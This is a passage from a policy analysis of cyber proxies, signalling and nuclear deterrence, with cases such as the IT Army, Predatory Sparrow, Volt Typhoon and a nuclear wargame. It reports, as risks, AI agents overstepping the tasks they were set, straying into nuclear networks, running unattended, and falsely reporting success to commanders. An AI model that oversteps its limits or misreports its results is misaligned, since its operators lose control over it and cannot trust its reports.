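Some sponsors act openly. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, publicly invited volunteers to join an "IT Army". Its Telegram channel posted Russian targets, starting with a list of 31 companies, banks and government bodies. The channel gained about 300,000 subscribers, though many probably did nothing. The volunteers mostly flooded websites with traffic. In June 2022, after the channel named an event in St Petersburg as a target, one of these attacks delayed Vladimir Putin's speech there by over an hour.

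Russia's foreign ministry warned that month that cyber attacks on Russian infrastructure, which it blamed on the United States and Ukraine, risked a direct military clash with the West. No such clash followed. But Russia was already fighting Ukraine with most of its conventional forces, and the volunteers' attacks were small, so its restraint is weak evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would respond to a damaging attack by foreign volunteers.

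Predatory Sparrow is closer to the pattern that worries people. It presents itself as an independent hacktivist group, but Iran and many outside analysts tie it to Israel, which has not acknowledged it. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, the group said it had destroyed data at Bank Sepah, a state bank it accused of financing Iran's military. The next day it took about $90 million in cryptocurrency from Nobitex, Iran's largest exchange, and sent it to addresses from which nobody could retrieve it, which suggests that the motive was not profit.

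Israel's silence convinced few people that it was uninvolved, and Iran did not need to establish who was responsible because Israeli aircraft were already over the country. Iran cut off most of the country's internet access during the war and cited cyber attacks as one reason. Because Iran has no nuclear weapons, the episode is also a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state would respond to an attack by a proxy.

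Escalation depends more on whether the victim believes the sponsor was responsible than on whether the sponsor can deny it. Pakistan denied any part in the Pahalgam attack, but India struck Pakistan anyway. A denial can still help a victim that would rather not retaliate, as long as its public accepts the denial. The most dangerous case is when the sponsor expects its denial to work and the victim has already decided not to believe it.

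Some cases will confuse even honest officials. The Chinese undergraduates in Anthropic's report worked in an espionage group that targeted roughly fifty organisations and collected public material on subjects that interest Chinese intelligence. Anthropic did not report any government order. The operators hacked by hand only against victims in China, while AI agents probed foreign governments. An Indian official who found those agents in a ministry's network could reasonably place the group on any of several rows of Healey's table.

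### Who controls the proxies

According to Weber, Maurer thinks states should want tighter control over proxies out of self-interest, to manage escalation and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. But a closer relationship is harder to deny.

The IT Army had surprisingly effective control over many of its volunteers. Anyone could join, and no officer could order a volunteer in Warsaw or Toronto to stop. But many volunteers ran programs that automatically fetched the current list of targets, so whoever maintained the list could redirect their attacks by changing it or stop them by emptying it. This control did not extend to volunteers who chose their own targets.

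Predatory Sparrow looks even more disciplined. When it disrupted Iranian petrol stations in 2023, it said it had warned emergency services and deliberately spared some stations. These are the group's own claims, but its choice of targets fits them. Its restraint makes it more plausible that the group is an Israeli state unit using a false name. If so, its behaviour is poor evidence of how loosely controlled volunteers act.

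AI could weaken or strengthen a sponsor's control over its proxies, depending on who runs the model. Sponsors influence proxies partly by supplying money, tools and training. The lone French-speaking hacktivist needed none of these from a government, and anyone with suitable computers can download and run an open-weight model. A government could instead let volunteers use agents on its own servers, where it could restrict their targets and shut down all the agents at once. That would give it about as much control over the volunteers as it has over its own staff, but would also make it legally responsible for much more of what the volunteers do.

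An AI agent also adds a second place where instructions can fail. As a hypothetical, suppose a volunteer stays within the sponsor's limits in 95% of operations and the agent follows the volunteer's instructions in 95%. If the failures are independent, about 10% of operations would break the limits, instead of 5%. India's computer emergency team has already reported agents that went beyond the tasks their developers had set.

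### After a ceasefire

When India and Pakistan agreed to stop fighting on 10 May 2025, India's foreign secretary said they would end all firing and military action on land, in the air and at sea. He did not mention cyberattacks, and a ban on them might not have stopped the hackers from Bangladesh, Indonesia and Morocco who had joined the conflict, because neither army commanded them.

The ceasefire survived their continued attacks, which suggests that governments can ignore minor hacking once they want peace. That may be harder if volunteers can do more damage. Suppose 1,000 hackers take part in a conflict and 99% stop when the armies do, leaving ten. Those ten would hardly have mattered in 2025, but if each breached as many organisations as the lone hacktivist did, together they would breach about 140. One of those might be a hospital, and its government would have to decide whether the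 other side had broken the ceasefire.

Some damage could also appear after attackers have stopped. The French-speaking hacktivist planted malicious code in a victim's backups, so that restoring the system would let the intruder back in. An engineer who restored such a system a week after a ceasefire would see what looked like a new attack. Agents can also keep running after people lose interest. In the espionage campaign involving the Chinese students, thirteen agents collected material from websites on a schedule, with nobody directing each run.

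State-linked hackers can also resume operations. Days after Israel and Iran stopped fighting in June 2025, Reuters reported that hackers the United States links to Iran were threatening to release more emails stolen from Donald Trump's associates. Weeks earlier, the hackers had said they were retired. Iran could use such threats to show defiance without firing a missile, but this one also made it harder to tell whether the conflict was over.

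Volunteer hackers sometimes accept limits. In October 2023, after the International Committee of the Red Cross published rules for civilian hackers, the IT Army and Killnet, a pro-Russian group, both said they would try to follow them. Neither promise included a way to verify compliance, and leaders of such groups can commit only the members who follow their instructions.

Governments could do more to prepare for hackers who keep attacking after a ceasefire. The ceasefire agreement could include a public appeal for hackers to stop and a promise by each side to act against servers that the other identifies. The UN expert group's guidance is useful for such requests because it allows a state to acknowledge a complaint without accepting that it is true. Pakistan could take down a server at India's request without admitting that it had ever known about the attackers, and India could do the same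 for Pakistan.

### A pledge not to pass on hacking tools

Pytlak recommends that India and Pakistan pledge to stop passing intrusion capabilities to non-state groups. She argues that states pass them on to escape blame, but that the capabilities then spread to people who are not bound by the rules for states. She recommends the pledge alongside a cyber hotline and better attribution.

The two governments have some common ground in the UN norms, which already call on states to prevent the spread of malicious tools. Kastelic (2026), in *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour*, reports that India reaffirmed the voluntary norms in the UN talks of 2021–2025, while Pakistan argued that they were inadequate and supported a binding treaty. They could therefore agree on the content of a pledge but disagree about its legal form. They could discuss it in the permanent forum that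 succeeded those talks. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, scheduled working meetings of the forum for 7–11 December 2026.

Checking compliance would be very difficult because a government can copy a program to a hacker's laptop without leaving anything for a rival to see. Each side would also interpret the pledge to suit itself. If APT36 were secretly a military unit, Pakistan could give it any tool without transferring anything to a non-state group. Governments can also lose tools unintentionally, as when the WannaCry malware spread with a technique stolen from the US National Security Agency.

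AI weakens the pledge further, because volunteers increasingly don't need a state's tools. Several of the groups in Anthropic's report used agent software for hacking that anyone can download. Kastelic also describes the UN members' concern about a growing commercial market in intrusion tools, which gives proxies another source of them.

A state can still give its proxies things they cannot easily download, such as a hidden foothold in a power company's network, stolen passwords for a military system, or intelligence on which substation supplies an air base. A pledge not to help proxies would be more useful if it covered access and target information as well as software. It would be hard to verify, but either government could honor it out of self-interest, because a volunteer who damages such a target may start a fight the sponsor did not want.

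## Cyber operations as threats and signals

Governments usually hide the access they have gained to a rival's networks, but a rival cannot be deterred by access it doesn't know about. A government that wants to warn its rival by hacking has to reveal some of what it can do, and the rival has to believe the warning. AI agents could affect both steps, since they make operations cheaper to stage and lost tools easier to replace.

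### What makes a signal believable

Any government can say it is willing to fight, even if it is bluffing. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make the claim believable. They can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands, for example with a public promise that would embarrass them at home if they broke it. Both are costly signals, acts that show resolve because a bluffing state would not find them worthwhile.

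Suppose a state wants its rival to withdraw from a disputed border post. The withdrawal is worth 20 to a state that would fight over the post and 10 to one that is bluffing. The rival initially thinks the two types are equally likely and will withdraw only if it becomes fairly sure that the state would fight. The state can try to convince the rival by staging a cyber operation, such as shutting down a port's booking system for an hour.

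| Cost of the operation | Resolved state's gain if the rival withdraws | Bluffing state's gain | Who stages it | Rival's belief that the state is resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 | −2 | Only the resolved state | Rises from 50% to 100% |
| 2 | 18 | 8 | Both | Stays at 50% |

If AI cuts the cost of the operation from 12 to 2, the rival learns nothing from it about the state's resolve. The rival stays where it is, so even a resolved state has wasted its effort.

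If AI cut the cost of a cyber operation to a sixth, a resolved state could spend as much as before by staging six operations instead of one. This would again convince its rival that it was serious, but if each operation had a 5% chance of doing serious unintended damage, the chance of at least one such accident would rise to about 26%.

The fall in cost would be most dangerous while it was new. A rival that still thought the operation cost 12 would withdraw on seeing it, so a bluffing state could spend 2 to win a concession worth 10. Once the rival learned that states could bluff this way, it might ignore a sincere warning.

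AI agents could reduce the labour an operation requires, but the operation would still use up access and expose the state to sanctions or retaliation. Agents could therefore remove most of the burden on the state if that burden is mostly labour, but would hardly change it if it is mostly the risk of retaliation.

Experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) support the idea that low-cost signals fail, with one exception. Sunk costs, tied hands and "installment costs", which a state pays over time, such as the upkeep of a base abroad, made a signal more credible only when the cost was high. When it was low, the signal did no better than a free one. The exception was "reducible costs", which a state pays in advance and can offset later by carrying out its threat. These made signals more credible even when they were low.

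Hidden access to a water company comes close to a reducible cost. The company has few secrets worth stealing, so the effort of getting in is worthwhile only if the attacker uses the access to do damage. A rival that discovers the access might take it seriously even knowing that AI agents made the break-in easy. But this extends Quek's idea beyond its original examples, and the rival could instead conclude that such easy access shows only that someone had an agent available.

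AI agents do not change the penalty that ties a leader's hands, because the public at home imposes it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although this creates a greater risk of war. Secret weapons are poorly suited to tying hands because the public cannot see whether the government kept its promise. In May 2025, Pakistan's claims of a cyberattack on India's power grid let its military tell Pakistanis that it had hit back, whether or not anyone in India lost power. A government that can make such claims has less to fear from breaking a promise to retaliate with a cyberattack, so its rival has less reason to believe the promise.

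Fearon's model also predicts that leaders who send costly signals never bluff. He admits it is puzzling that this does not seem to hold in every real case.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Nuclear threats have a different problem, which underlies the stability–instability paradox. Carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so a rival will doubt it however much a government spends on signals. The economist Thomas Schelling's solution was the "threat that leaves something to chance". A government takes a step that might lead to war by accident, rather than threatening to start one, and the rival has to decide how much of that risk to accept. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* quotes Schelling's description of this as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war".

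*The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) retells Schelling's comparison of brinkmanship to two mountaineers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but either can dance on loose gravel until the other gives in. The American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 worked similarly by raising the chance that someone would open fire.

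Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, also worked out how large a risk to threaten. In his model, a state gains 1 if its rival gives in, and the rival gains 1 if it defies the threat and the state doesn't carry it out. If the state does carry it out, the rival loses X and the state loses Y. Let π be the probability that the state carries out the threat after defiance, and P the probability that the threat fails for an unrelated reason, such as a message that never arrives. The rival gives in if π is above 1/(1 + X). The threat is worth making only if π is also below (1 − P)/(P × Y).

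With X at 9, Y at 20 and P at 20%, the risk has to be between 10% and 20%. A 12% risk gives the state an expected gain of 0.32. Punishment that is certain to follow defiance gives it an expected loss of 3.2, because one threat in five fails and carrying out the punishment would do the state so much harm.

A state would struggle to make a threat of this kind by releasing an AI agent into a rival's power grid. Nobody can be sure where the agent will stop, but the state would have to keep the risk within that range, and it has no good way to measure how likely the agent is to cause a disaster. An actual risk of 1% would be too low to move the rival, while one of 40% would be reckless. The rival also has to recognise the risk, so a secret intrusion that might go wrong adds danger without putting any pressure on the other side.

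Pauly and McDermott criticise Schelling for overlooking the role of people in nuclear crises. Accidents do not start nuclear wars by themselves, because leaders still choose how to respond, and fear, anger or humiliation can affect that choice. Pauly and McDermott trace the risk to accidents and to how well leaders control their own emotions and other people. AI agents could cause more accidents, and an agent that exceeds its orders resembles an officer who does the same. If an agent blacked out a city by mistake, the danger would come from how a frightened prime minister responded.

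### Showing a weapon without losing it

Libicki (2013) writes in *Brandishing cyberattack capabilities*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, that deterrence requires rivals to have a good idea of what reprisals they might face, but cyber weapons are hard to demonstrate. According to a summary in ClearanceJobs' *Hacking for Changing* (2013), Libicki thought a demonstration would declare a capability, suggest when the state might use it, and indicate that using it would hurt.

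A missile test can do all this without making the missile any less useful. Schelling saw that proving some other weapons work may help the enemy prepare a defence. Software makes this problem unusually direct, because a victim that learns which flaw an attacker relies on can repair it. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, proposed revealing capabilities selectively to get round this.

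Healey (2023) thinks academics have exaggerated how much a cyber tool loses its value once revealed. Hackers go on exploiting vulnerabilities for years, so a tool stays useful long after its owner has revealed it publicly.

When a state reveals a cyber tool to a rival, its expected loss is roughly the chance that the target repairs the flaw multiplied by the cost of replacing the tool. AI raises this loss by speeding up repairs but lowers it by speeding up the search for new flaws. Similarly, faster repair gives an intruder more reason to use access before losing it, unless new flaws become easy enough to find. A state deciding whether to demonstrate a tool would weigh the expected loss against what it would gain.

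| Who has capable AI | Chance of repair | Cost of replacement | Expected loss | Worth revealing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 50 | 20 | Yes |
| Only the target | 90% | 50 | 45 | No |
| Only the attacker | 40% | 5 | 2 | Yes |
| Both | 90% | 5 | 4.5 | Yes |

The chance of repair cannot exceed 100%, so better defence can at most multiply the loss by 2.5 in this example. The effort needed to replace lost access could fall to a tenth or a hundredth of what it was. Easier replacement should therefore outweigh better defence wherever agents can find another way in, as they often can at a badly run water company. Access to a well-guarded military network is much harder to replace, so a state that has it is in the table's second row and will keep quiet about it.

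When a state loses almost nothing by revealing a tool, the port example applies again. The demonstration proves that the state has the skill, but it is weak evidence of whether the state would fight. It may not even prove much skill, if any government could have staged the same demonstration with a downloaded model.

Agents might also make some demonstrations unnecessary. Lohn suggests that defenders could test themselves with the same AI tools their adversaries have, or similar ones. Indian officials could try an open-weight model on one of their own regional grid centres and learn roughly what Pakistani hackers could do with it, but not whether those hackers were already inside or what they intended.

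### Volt Typhoon

The most prominent case of pre-positioning between nuclear-armed rivals is that of Volt Typhoon, a group that the United States ties to the Chinese government. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) dates its intrusions into infrastructure on Guam and the American mainland to mid-2021. Guam has large American military bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. In May 2023 Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. *A Tale of Two Typhoons* (Lonergan and Poznansky, 2025) distinguishes Volt Typhoon from Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that broke into phone networks to spy on Americans.

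Volt Typhoon's hackers worked to stay hidden, which is not how people behave when they are sending a message. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that they reach their targets through short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices. They work in sessions of about four hours, clean up afterwards, and can build a new chain in under two minutes. Michael Horka of Black Lotus Labs, who led the research, said the hackers put considerable effort purely into making their operations hard to discover and trace.

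After American officials made the access public, Chinese officials reportedly linked the intrusions to growing American support for Taiwan. They did so at a secret meeting in Geneva in December 2024, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Schneier's *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*. The remarks were "indirect and somewhat ambiguous", but most of the Americans present took them as a tacit admission. Taiwan News identifies the speaker as Wang Lei, a senior Chinese cyber official, and quotes a former American official who also heard "a warning to the US about Taiwan". The Americans were used to hearing that a criminal group was to blame, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

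By Fearon's standard this was a weak signal. The United States had already accused China in public, so a tacit admission conceded little. The meeting was private, so no Chinese leader would lose face by failing to follow through, and the vague wording made the remarks easy to take back. The account also rests on unnamed sources. The remarks did supply the second item on Libicki's list. The Americans already knew about the access, and now they had heard a Chinese official connect it to Taiwan.

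China kept the capability after it was exposed. In early 2024 the FBI and the Justice Department disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked devices that the group had been using, and the group then relied more heavily on the short-lived chains. Black Lotus Labs has warned hundreds of victims, but Horka says that "there isn't one network to take down". This supports Healey's view of how long revealed capabilities last. Kapko's article credits discipline and organisation rather than AI. The hackers can rebuild the route to a target in two minutes, but a lost foothold inside a power company probably takes much longer to replace.

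### American code in Russia's grid

In June 2019 The New York Times reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling code inside Russia's electric grid, partly as a warning to Vladimir Putin. National Security Council officials declined to comment but said they had no national security concerns about the details the newspaper planned to publish, which suggests that at least some of them wanted Moscow to read the story. President Donald Trump said the story was untrue and called it a "virtual act of treason". The newspaper had also reported that officials hesitated to describe the operations to him in detail.

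Russian officials had to interpret a threat that the American president denied. In Fearon's terms, the denial untied his hands, because nobody could blame him for failing to carry out a threat he said did not exist. The denial could also make the story more alarming to a Russian official. If American officers were running operations in the grid without telling the president much, an accident was more likely, which is closer to Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

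It is hard to credit the warning with any effect. About three months later Russian hackers got into SolarWinds, an American software company, and used its products to spy on government agencies. The warning may not have been meant to cover spying. Russia had never blacked out an American city before 2019, so the fact that it has not done so since is little evidence that the warning worked.

### Punishment and denial

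Deterrence by punishment works only if a rival expects to be identified. The United States identified China as the sponsor of Volt Typhoon, but the hacking continued. *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi for the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that American efforts to deter China's cyberattacks have not changed its behaviour.

Ferren and colleagues describe intrusions that give China dormant access it could use to wreak havoc during a conflict. China may be holding back because it fears American retaliation, or it may be saving the access for a war over Taiwan. Outside observers cannot tell which explanation is right until such a war begins.

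Iran has been less restrained. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren and Segal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 at least 12 American states were dealing with attacks on the industrial controllers of water utilities, and that some utilities lost pressure. The Telegraph reported in August that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days. The same month, the American cybersecurity agency warned of hackers using an AI-generated script against industrial controllers like those at the water utilities. The United States and Britain did not deter these attacks, although both have nuclear weapons and much stronger armed forces than Iran. The United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites the year before, so the hackers may have been taking revenge.

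Deterrence by denial does not require identifying the attacker, and AI might strengthen it. Ferren and colleagues note that current models can harden software at scale, although they can also exploit flaws faster than defenders fix them. Cheaper attacks also make denial harder. An attacker who gains 10 from a success and pays 1 per attempt will give up if the chance of success is below 10%. If AI agents cut the cost per attempt to 0.1, defenders have to get that chance below 1%.

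Many potential victims are far from able to deter attacks by denial. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, said on a Lawfare podcast that expecting this of some of Volt Typhoon's victims was "so far from possible" that he could not consider it.

Americans disagree about what to do in the meantime. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, treats weak defences as a reason to signal strength more firmly to Xi Jinping. *China Is Winning the Cyberwar*, an essay that calls for a new deterrence policy, argues that offensive threats are credible only with robust defence, and that AI is the key to that defence. The essay's argument fits Fearon's logic better, because a president whose own water systems might fail in an exchange has more reason to bluff, and Chinese officials, whose hackers have been inside those systems, know how weak they are.

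Hacking can also support a threat to use other weapons. Libicki (2018) gives the example of a government that trusts its air defences until its own experts warn that American hackers could disable them. An air raid then looks more likely to succeed, which should make the government more cautious. But Libicki thinks this is unlikely to weigh much in a decision.

### Declared thresholds

A government can also try to deter attacks by announcing in advance what it will not tolerate.

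| State | What it has declared | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2021 cyber security policy | A cyberattack on critical infrastructure is an act of aggression | How Pakistan would respond, and how bad the attack has to be |
| India, 2024 joint doctrine for cyberspace operations | The three armed services will combine attack and defence | What would trigger retaliation, at least in the government's public summary |
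| United States, 2011 cyberspace strategy | It will respond to hostile acts in cyberspace as to any other threat, when warranted | Which acts warrant it |

In March 2025, Devanny and Laudrain (2025) described significant ambiguity about India's cyber doctrine in *Interpreting India's Cyber Statecraft*, and could not tell whether it was deliberate. India published a version of the doctrine that August, three months after the fighting with Pakistan. Devanny and Laudrain also ask whether India might one day find it useful to be more open about its cyber operations, as Britain's National Cyber Force was in a 2023 publication, to reduce the risk of misperception. If India were more open, Pakistan might learn which intrusions India regards as ordinary spying.

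A rival can more easily cross a vague red line without knowing it, but if the line is precise, the rival learns how much it can get away with.

Another weakness of Pakistan's threshold is that it depends on the target. AI agents could attack a power company thousands of times in a day, mostly without doing harm. If Pakistan treated every attempt as aggression, it would have to retaliate constantly or show that the policy meant little. A threshold based on effects, such as hospitals losing power for a day, would be harder to cross by accident and easier for both sides to check. However, it would also give attackers a reason to stay just below it, for example by cutting power for 23 hours.

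### The case against deterrence

In *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue that most of this debate starts from the wrong model, deterrence. Deterrence suits nuclear weapons, where success means that nobody uses them. But states hack one another every day because their networks are always connected, and they gain by taking information and access rather than by making threats. They think a government that waits for an attack and then punishes it will fall further behind, so it should find its own weaknesses first and keep disrupting its rivals' campaigns. In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted a version of this approach, which it calls persistent engagement.

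They expect rivals to learn from each other's conduct which acts stay short of war. Hu (2025), a US Army lieutenant, is also optimistic in the essay *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence*. Hu thinks that nuclear-armed states need some outlet for competition, that hacking kills fewer people than border fighting or proxy wars, and that these states will come to prefer it.

Volt Typhoon fits the theory's description of constant contact well, but it gives less support to the theory's remedy. Ferren and colleagues find that American offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns without meaningfully reducing China's capacity, and another Council on Foreign Relations article, *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, calls China's operators "highly resilient to disruption". If hacking carries so little penalty, the theory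 also does not easily explain why states that could damage a rival's power grid so rarely do. Fear of retaliation is the obvious explanation. Constant contact may describe spying and the search for access, while deterrence still limits destructive attacks.

Healey and Jervis's distinction between quiet times and acute crises applies here too. If Indian hackers shut down APT36's servers in a quiet month, Pakistan would probably see it as routine, but on the night of 9 May 2025, Pakistani officers might have taken the same act for the start of an air raid.

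AI could make a rival's conduct harder to interpret. Lohn expects that attackers who trusted agents to break in quickly would have less need to pre-position, but that spying would continue and the number of intrusions could grow. Officials who try to learn a rival's limits from thousands of small intrusions may mostly learn how the rival's AI model tends to behave. Lohn also thinks agents could make a rival's intentions clearer, because defenders who captured one might be able to question it about its purpose, which they cannot do with ordinary malware. Learning that an agent in a power company's network had orders only to copy files would be reassuring, unless its operators could send it new orders.

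## Intrusions into nuclear command systems

An agent that only copies files is more alarming when the files belong to a nuclear force. Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Governments keep nearly everything about these systems secret, including any break-ins, so scholars have to rely on theory, a few cases from non-nuclear military networks and one large wargame.

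### What an intruder could disrupt

Lindsay (2019), a scholar of cyber conflict, writes that the difficulty of gaining remote access to nuclear command systems and controlling them unnoticed "cannot be overstated". But accidents have already caused some of the effects that a hacker might want. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, describe how faulty computer parts, and once a training tape loaded by mistake, gave American air-defence staff false signs of a missile launch, though the staff caught the errors.

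Jacquelyn Schneider (2026) argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that the effect of an attack depends on the structure of the targeted network. For most of the nuclear age, warning of a missile launch came from a few satellites, and losing one mattered a great deal. Advanced forces now have many overlapping sensors, and an attacker would need a separate way into each. However, the sensors send their data to a few processing centres. Cutting a centre's power would probably disable it only briefly, which would mainly help an attacker who was about to strike. Schneider worries more about intruders who alter the data, because operators who discover a few false readings may stop believing the true ones.

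Aircraft, submarines and missiles have become fewer and more expensive, so each one matters more. A hidden flaw in a part that many weapons share could affect much of an arsenal, and a state that was sure its rival's weapons had such a flaw might risk striking first. Planting the flaw would take years. Schneider thinks a more likely danger is that the controls of a crew on alert fail during a crisis, and the crew has to guess whether a war has begun.

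Command posts are the hardest and most dangerous targets to break into. Governments limit how many people can order a nuclear launch, and how many communication links reach them, so that a rogue officer cannot start a war. These limits also mean that losing a few links could cut leaders off from their weapons.

AI agents would probably help least here. They can do much of the software work, but the most dangerous attacks Schneider describes also require physical access, equipment close to the target, or years inside a supplier's factory.

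### Spying that looks like preparation

A state that finds an intruder in its nuclear network cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) describes how this could turn a crisis between the United States and China into a fight. The intruder would probably have broken in months or years earlier, but defenders are most likely to find it once a crisis begins, because they search harder then. They would rather clean the network before deciding anything, but that takes time. Leaders who expect the network to fail have a reason to use their forces while it still works.

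The intruder can do little to reassure the victim. Admitting to an intrusion helps the victim remove it, and a promise only to spy means little because the intruder can change its purpose overnight. There is some evidence that the hackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015 had started out as spies.

American officials have jumped to conclusions about cyber intrusions before. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers got into its military networks. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton 2020) reports that officials assumed Iraq was responsible. The hackers turned out to be teenagers in Canada, Israel and the United States. Later that year, and into 1999, Russian hackers broke into unclassified American networks, and the deputy defence secretary told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The United States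 responded by hacking Russian computers to gather intelligence.

Neither case led to the use of force, but neither took place during a crisis with a nuclear rival. Buchanan and Cunningham also give reasons why leaders might hold back even in such a crisis. Leaders may doubt that the attack would do much damage, fear blaming the wrong country, or think the dispute is not worth a war. Uncertainty about the intruder's purpose could help moderate officials argue for waiting. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk "cannot be dismissed".

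Spying can be threatening even when the victim correctly identifies it as spying. Acton points out that a government learns whether its camouflage has fooled a satellite only if somebody attacks what it was hiding. A government that finds an intruder in its computer networks, however, knows that at least some of its defences have failed. If the stolen files include the positions of mobile missiles, the rival could use them to plan a strike.

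### Networks that serve two forces

Many states use the same satellites, radars and communications for conventional and nuclear operations. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton 2018) warns that non-nuclear weapons increasingly threaten these shared systems, including ones in space or far from any likely battlefield. A state fighting a conventional war has good reason to disable a satellite that guides its enemy's bombers, even if the satellite also carries nuclear orders and losing it could make the enemy fear for its nuclear force.

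Cyber attacks could also cause this by accident, because malicious software can spread. Every nuclear-armed state except Britain has aircraft or missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, and these weapons may connect conventional and nuclear networks even where engineers have tried to keep them apart. Using AI agents to explore these networks increases the risk. An agent ordered to map an air-defence system might follow a connection into a nuclear one, and its operators might not learn of the mistake until the victim did. In October 2026, CERT-In reported agents that had similarly strayed beyond their tasks.

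A state can misread a cyberattack on its nuclear command or warning systems even if it does not fear losing its whole arsenal. In Acton's example, the United States is at war with Russia. American missile defences use early-warning data, so American officials who thought hackers had attacked the warning system might conclude that Russia was clearing the way for nuclear missiles. The 2018 American nuclear policy explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to a non-nuclear attack on command and warning systems.

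Officials might also believe an attack has occurred when none has. Skilled intruders leave few traces, so finding no evidence of an intrusion would not reassure officials. When an old component fails, the engineers responsible for it may prefer to blame hackers.

### An advantage the attacker has to hide

Gartzke and Lindsay think intrusions that the victim doesn't discover are worse than the discovered ones that most writers worry about. Nuclear deterrence works partly because states can show off their weapons. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Moscow without making them much less dangerous, since a single missile that got through could destroy a city. By contrast, an attacker who reveals access to a command network is likely to lose it.

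If one state secretly gains the ability to stop its rival's launch orders, it has little reason to back down in a crisis. Neither does the rival, which still believes its missiles will fly. Each expects the other to give way, and the first state cannot correct the rival's mistaken belief without giving up its advantage.

Gartzke and Lindsay consider what would happen if the victim found the intrusion or wrongly believed it had found one.

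| What the victim finds | The network is safe | An attacker controls part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | Higher risk of war, because the victim is overconfident |
| An intrusion it cannot repair | The rival can bluff, or the victim may strike while it can | The rival can extract concessions, or the victim may strike while it can |
| An intrusion it repairs | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

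AI tools that help defenders find intruders would move states down this table. Victims would be less likely to enter a war counting on weapons they had already lost, but they would more often find problems they could not fix in time. It would be safest if tools for repairing networks improved at least as fast as tools for searching them.

There is some Cold War evidence that states want this kind of access. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents describing an American programme called CANOPY WING. Its aims included blocking Soviet communications immediately before an attack. Gartzke and Lindsay note that the plan would have made little sense without a strike on the missiles themselves, because the Soviet Union would soon have restored its communications.

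They also accept an argument against their theory, which is that governments know secret intrusions are possible and may behave more carefully if they doubt their own arsenals. They still expect most governments to underestimate the problem.

### What 115 teams did in a wargame

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a wargame that tested some of these ideas with 580 players in 115 teams. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% had nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour.

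In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up a revolt in a border region and seized the region. In the second, the neighbour invaded and considered using nuclear weapons first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, and nobody played the neighbour.

The organisers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon to use against them. Some teams were in both groups and others were in neither.

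| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used its cyber weapon, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the weapon, own system safe | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Had the weapon, own system vulnerable | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| No weapon, own system vulnerable | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had at most 29 teams, so 21% is about six teams and 11% about three. The difference between those two groups could easily be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the difference between teams with the cyber weapon and teams without it.

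Fear of losing control did not push teams into striking first. Players who knew only that their own system was vulnerable often said this made them more careful with nuclear weapons, partly because they doubted the weapons would work. Confidence in the cyber weapon was more dangerous. Of the 43 teams that planned to attack the neighbour's nuclear forces in the second scenario, 20 planned to use the cyber weapon alone, 19 planned to combine it with other attacks, such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. Over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

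Some teams with vulnerable command systems handed launch authority to lower commanders or to automatic systems so that hackers could not block a response. One team ordered its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if an attack on its command system succeeded.

The organisers deliberately made the cyber weapon more effective than a real one would probably be. Vulnerable teams knew they were vulnerable, so the game did not test Gartzke and Lindsay's case of a victim that is unaware. The results do fit their theory about attackers, since a hidden advantage made teams bolder.

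AI agents sometimes falsely report success, which could also make commanders bolder. A general who believed an agent had disabled an enemy's launch system might approve an air strike that depended on the system being disabled, with no safe way to test the claim beforehand.

### When acting early pays

A leader who finds an intruder has to weigh the risk of waiting when an attack is coming against the risk of acting when none is. Let p be the probability that an attack is coming, S the loss that acting early prevents if it is, and C the harm that acting early causes if it is not. Acting early is better on average only if p × S > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C/(C + S).

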